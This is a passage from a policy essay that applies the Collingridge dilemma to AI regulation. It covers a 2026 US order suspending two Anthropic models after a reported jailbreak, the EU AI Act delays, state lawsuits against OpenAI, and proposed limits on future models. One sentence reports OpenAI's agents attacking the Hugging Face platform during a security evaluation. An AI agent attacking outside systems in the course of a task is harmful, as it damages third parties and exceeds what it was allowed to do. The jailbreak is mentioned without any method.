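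The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards against misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the weakness narrow and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It still complied and apologised to customers. Unlike Uber, it did not ask them to write to officials.

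Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials often use that law to stop shipments of chips to particular buyers in China, but they had never used it so broadly. A senior Commerce official told Congress that no other agency reviewed the decision (S&P Global, 2026). One department was therefore able to remove two leading models within hours, probably under a law that predates ChatGPT.

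However, this is a weak test of entrenchment. The models had been on sale for only days, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. Customers could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, so most of them lost the $5 in the earlier example rather than the $50.

The way the government lifted the controls fits the argument better. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, while everyone else waited. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The customers with the most influence or the greatest need therefore got their access back first. That may be a sign of dependence, or those customers may just have been the easiest to vet.

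Anthropic made concessions too. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to let the government test new models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at any time. In this case, needing investors' money probably made the company easier to regulate.

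Since then the US government has tried to act before models are released. An executive order from June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order also sets up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a compulsory system would need. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in August but has not published it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

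Checking a model before release largely avoids the problem Collingridge described, because nobody depends on it yet. But if the rules are secret, companies cannot plan for them, and voters cannot tell whether officials are protecting the public or punishing a company they dislike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June order as arbitrary, because officials had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous.

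### What Europe delayed

The EU has passed a law postponing some of its AI rules. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 (not delayed) |
| Labels on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale |
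| Ban on "nudifier" apps and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 (new) |
| Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | December 2, 2027 (was August 2, 2026) |
| Duties on AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (was August 2, 2027) |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards existed. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those dates make another quiet postponement harder.

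Entrenchment does not explain this pattern well. The general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and Claude have far more users than any hiring tool, and their makers got no such delay. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models still apply. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

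The high-risk rules, however, favour products that arrive early. A system already on the market on December 2, 2027 has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 may avoid the duties for years, while a rival that launches the same tool in January 2028 has to meet them all. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The EU delayed the date by 16 months, which allows more products to qualify for this exemption.

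The exemption may not last long for most AI products, because their makers change them so often. But it gives a company a reason not to improve an old system or make it safer.

The new ban on nudifier apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, shows that lawmakers can also outlaw AI products already in use. Few users of these apps would defend them in public. The ban also covers more general systems if they can foreseeably produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. Their makers can comply by adding safeguards, so ordinary users lose very little.

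### More users, more rules and more lawsuits

Wide use can also create demand for regulation. In one manual count of AI regulatory events between 2015 and 2025, the average rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards.

That is the opposite of what a simple version of the entrenchment argument predicts, but the count has serious limits. The rates imply only about 14 events before the launch and 37 after it. The count weights strict and mild laws equally, and statistical tests could not establish whether public attention caused the increase. Binding rules also rose only 2.4-fold, while the share of American businesses using AI rose more than eightfold from early 2023.

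China's experience suggests that a government can recover from regulating too early. China issued rules on synthetic content on November 25, 2022. ChatGPT appeared five days later and made them inadequate, as Neuillé (2025) describes in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*. New rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Chinese regulators still acted after ChatGPT's success, although most of the products they were regulating were still new.

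A product with more users can also harm more people, which can lead to lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, Tech Policy Press reports. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". California sued in November over an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times. The agents were taking part in a security evaluation at the time, so state law may also apply to what a company does in testing.

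Courts have not decided these cases, but lawsuits changed the tobacco industry after Congress had largely failed to. Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994. Four years later, the companies agreed with 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters. The settlement was much easier to accept than a ban because smokers could still buy cigarettes.

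### Products in use and models not yet built

Collingridge's argument applies best to withdrawing a product, though even then much depends on how long people have used it and what they could use instead. The June order was close to the easiest possible case. No government has yet tried to withdraw a leading model that businesses had relied on for a year, or every model above some level of ability. Resistance to either would probably be much stronger.

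The argument applies much less to adding duties, because users keep the product and the company pays most of the cost. American car makers fought safety rules from the 1960s on, but people kept their cars and the cars became safer. *Regulate or Compete?* gives an example from credit cards. In 1974 Congress limited how much cardholders had to pay for fraudulent charges. Card companies then had to bear the losses, and they built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud. A large, rich industry can also afford testing and audits more easily than a young one. For duties of this kind, lobbying is a bigger obstacle than entrenchment.

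A limit on models that nobody has built yet takes nothing away from users. By Collingridge's reasoning, it should be easy to impose, and the difficulty should be proving that the future model is dangerous. Investment makes such a limit harder to impose, because investors have already paid for the next models. Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute for the years to 2030, and their valuations depend on better models bringing in the revenue to pay for it. Shareholders, lenders and chip makers would therefore resist a limit on a model even before it exists.

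The cost to AI companies of a limit on new models depends on whether they could use the compute for something else. Anthropic uses far more compute for research, training and other internal work than for serving customers. If a limit had freed half of that internal compute in the first half of 2026, the company could have more than doubled the compute it used for customers, at a time when it often had too little. A data centre would therefore still have value if its owner were barred from training a bigger model in it. The companies would lose some of the growth that their share prices assume, but if the limit covered every company, none would lose customers to a rival's newer model.

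Governments have paused research before anyone had a product to sell. The UCLA article describes a US moratorium on funding for experiments that might make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between people. The government funded much of this work, so it could impose the moratorium by withholding money. Private investors fund frontier AI, so a government that wants to pause it needs a law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced development. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. If so, the precursor clause would force the withdrawal of some current models, and the bill would face opposition from users as well as investors. That month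 Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would leave existing chatbots available, but it would disrupt AI companies' own research, which already relies heavily on AI.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, that could mean requiring companies to keep an older model ready, so that a regulator can withdraw the newest one without cutting customers off. Investors and lenders could help by making compute contracts easier to cancel. Anthropic can already cancel most of its xAI deal at short notice. If it could cancel more of its contracts this easily, a limit on future models would cost it less, but its suppliers would carry more of the risk and would probably charge for it.
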